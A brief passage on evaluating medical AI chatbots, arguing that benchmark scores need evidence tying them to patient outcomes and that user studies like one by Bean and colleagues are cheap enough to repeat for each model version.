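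The hospital also needs evidence that the right choice helps the patient. Doctors already have good reason to think that going to hospital helps a three-week-old baby with a fever. That evidence is missing for the quality of a clinician's notes, which improved in Kenya without a clear change in patients' recovery. A drug trial can use a substitute measure such as blood pressure if earlier research has linked it to patients' health, and a benchmark score would need the same kind of evidence.

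Testing how people use a model can be quick. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total. A developer could afford to repeat such a study for every major version of a chatbot.
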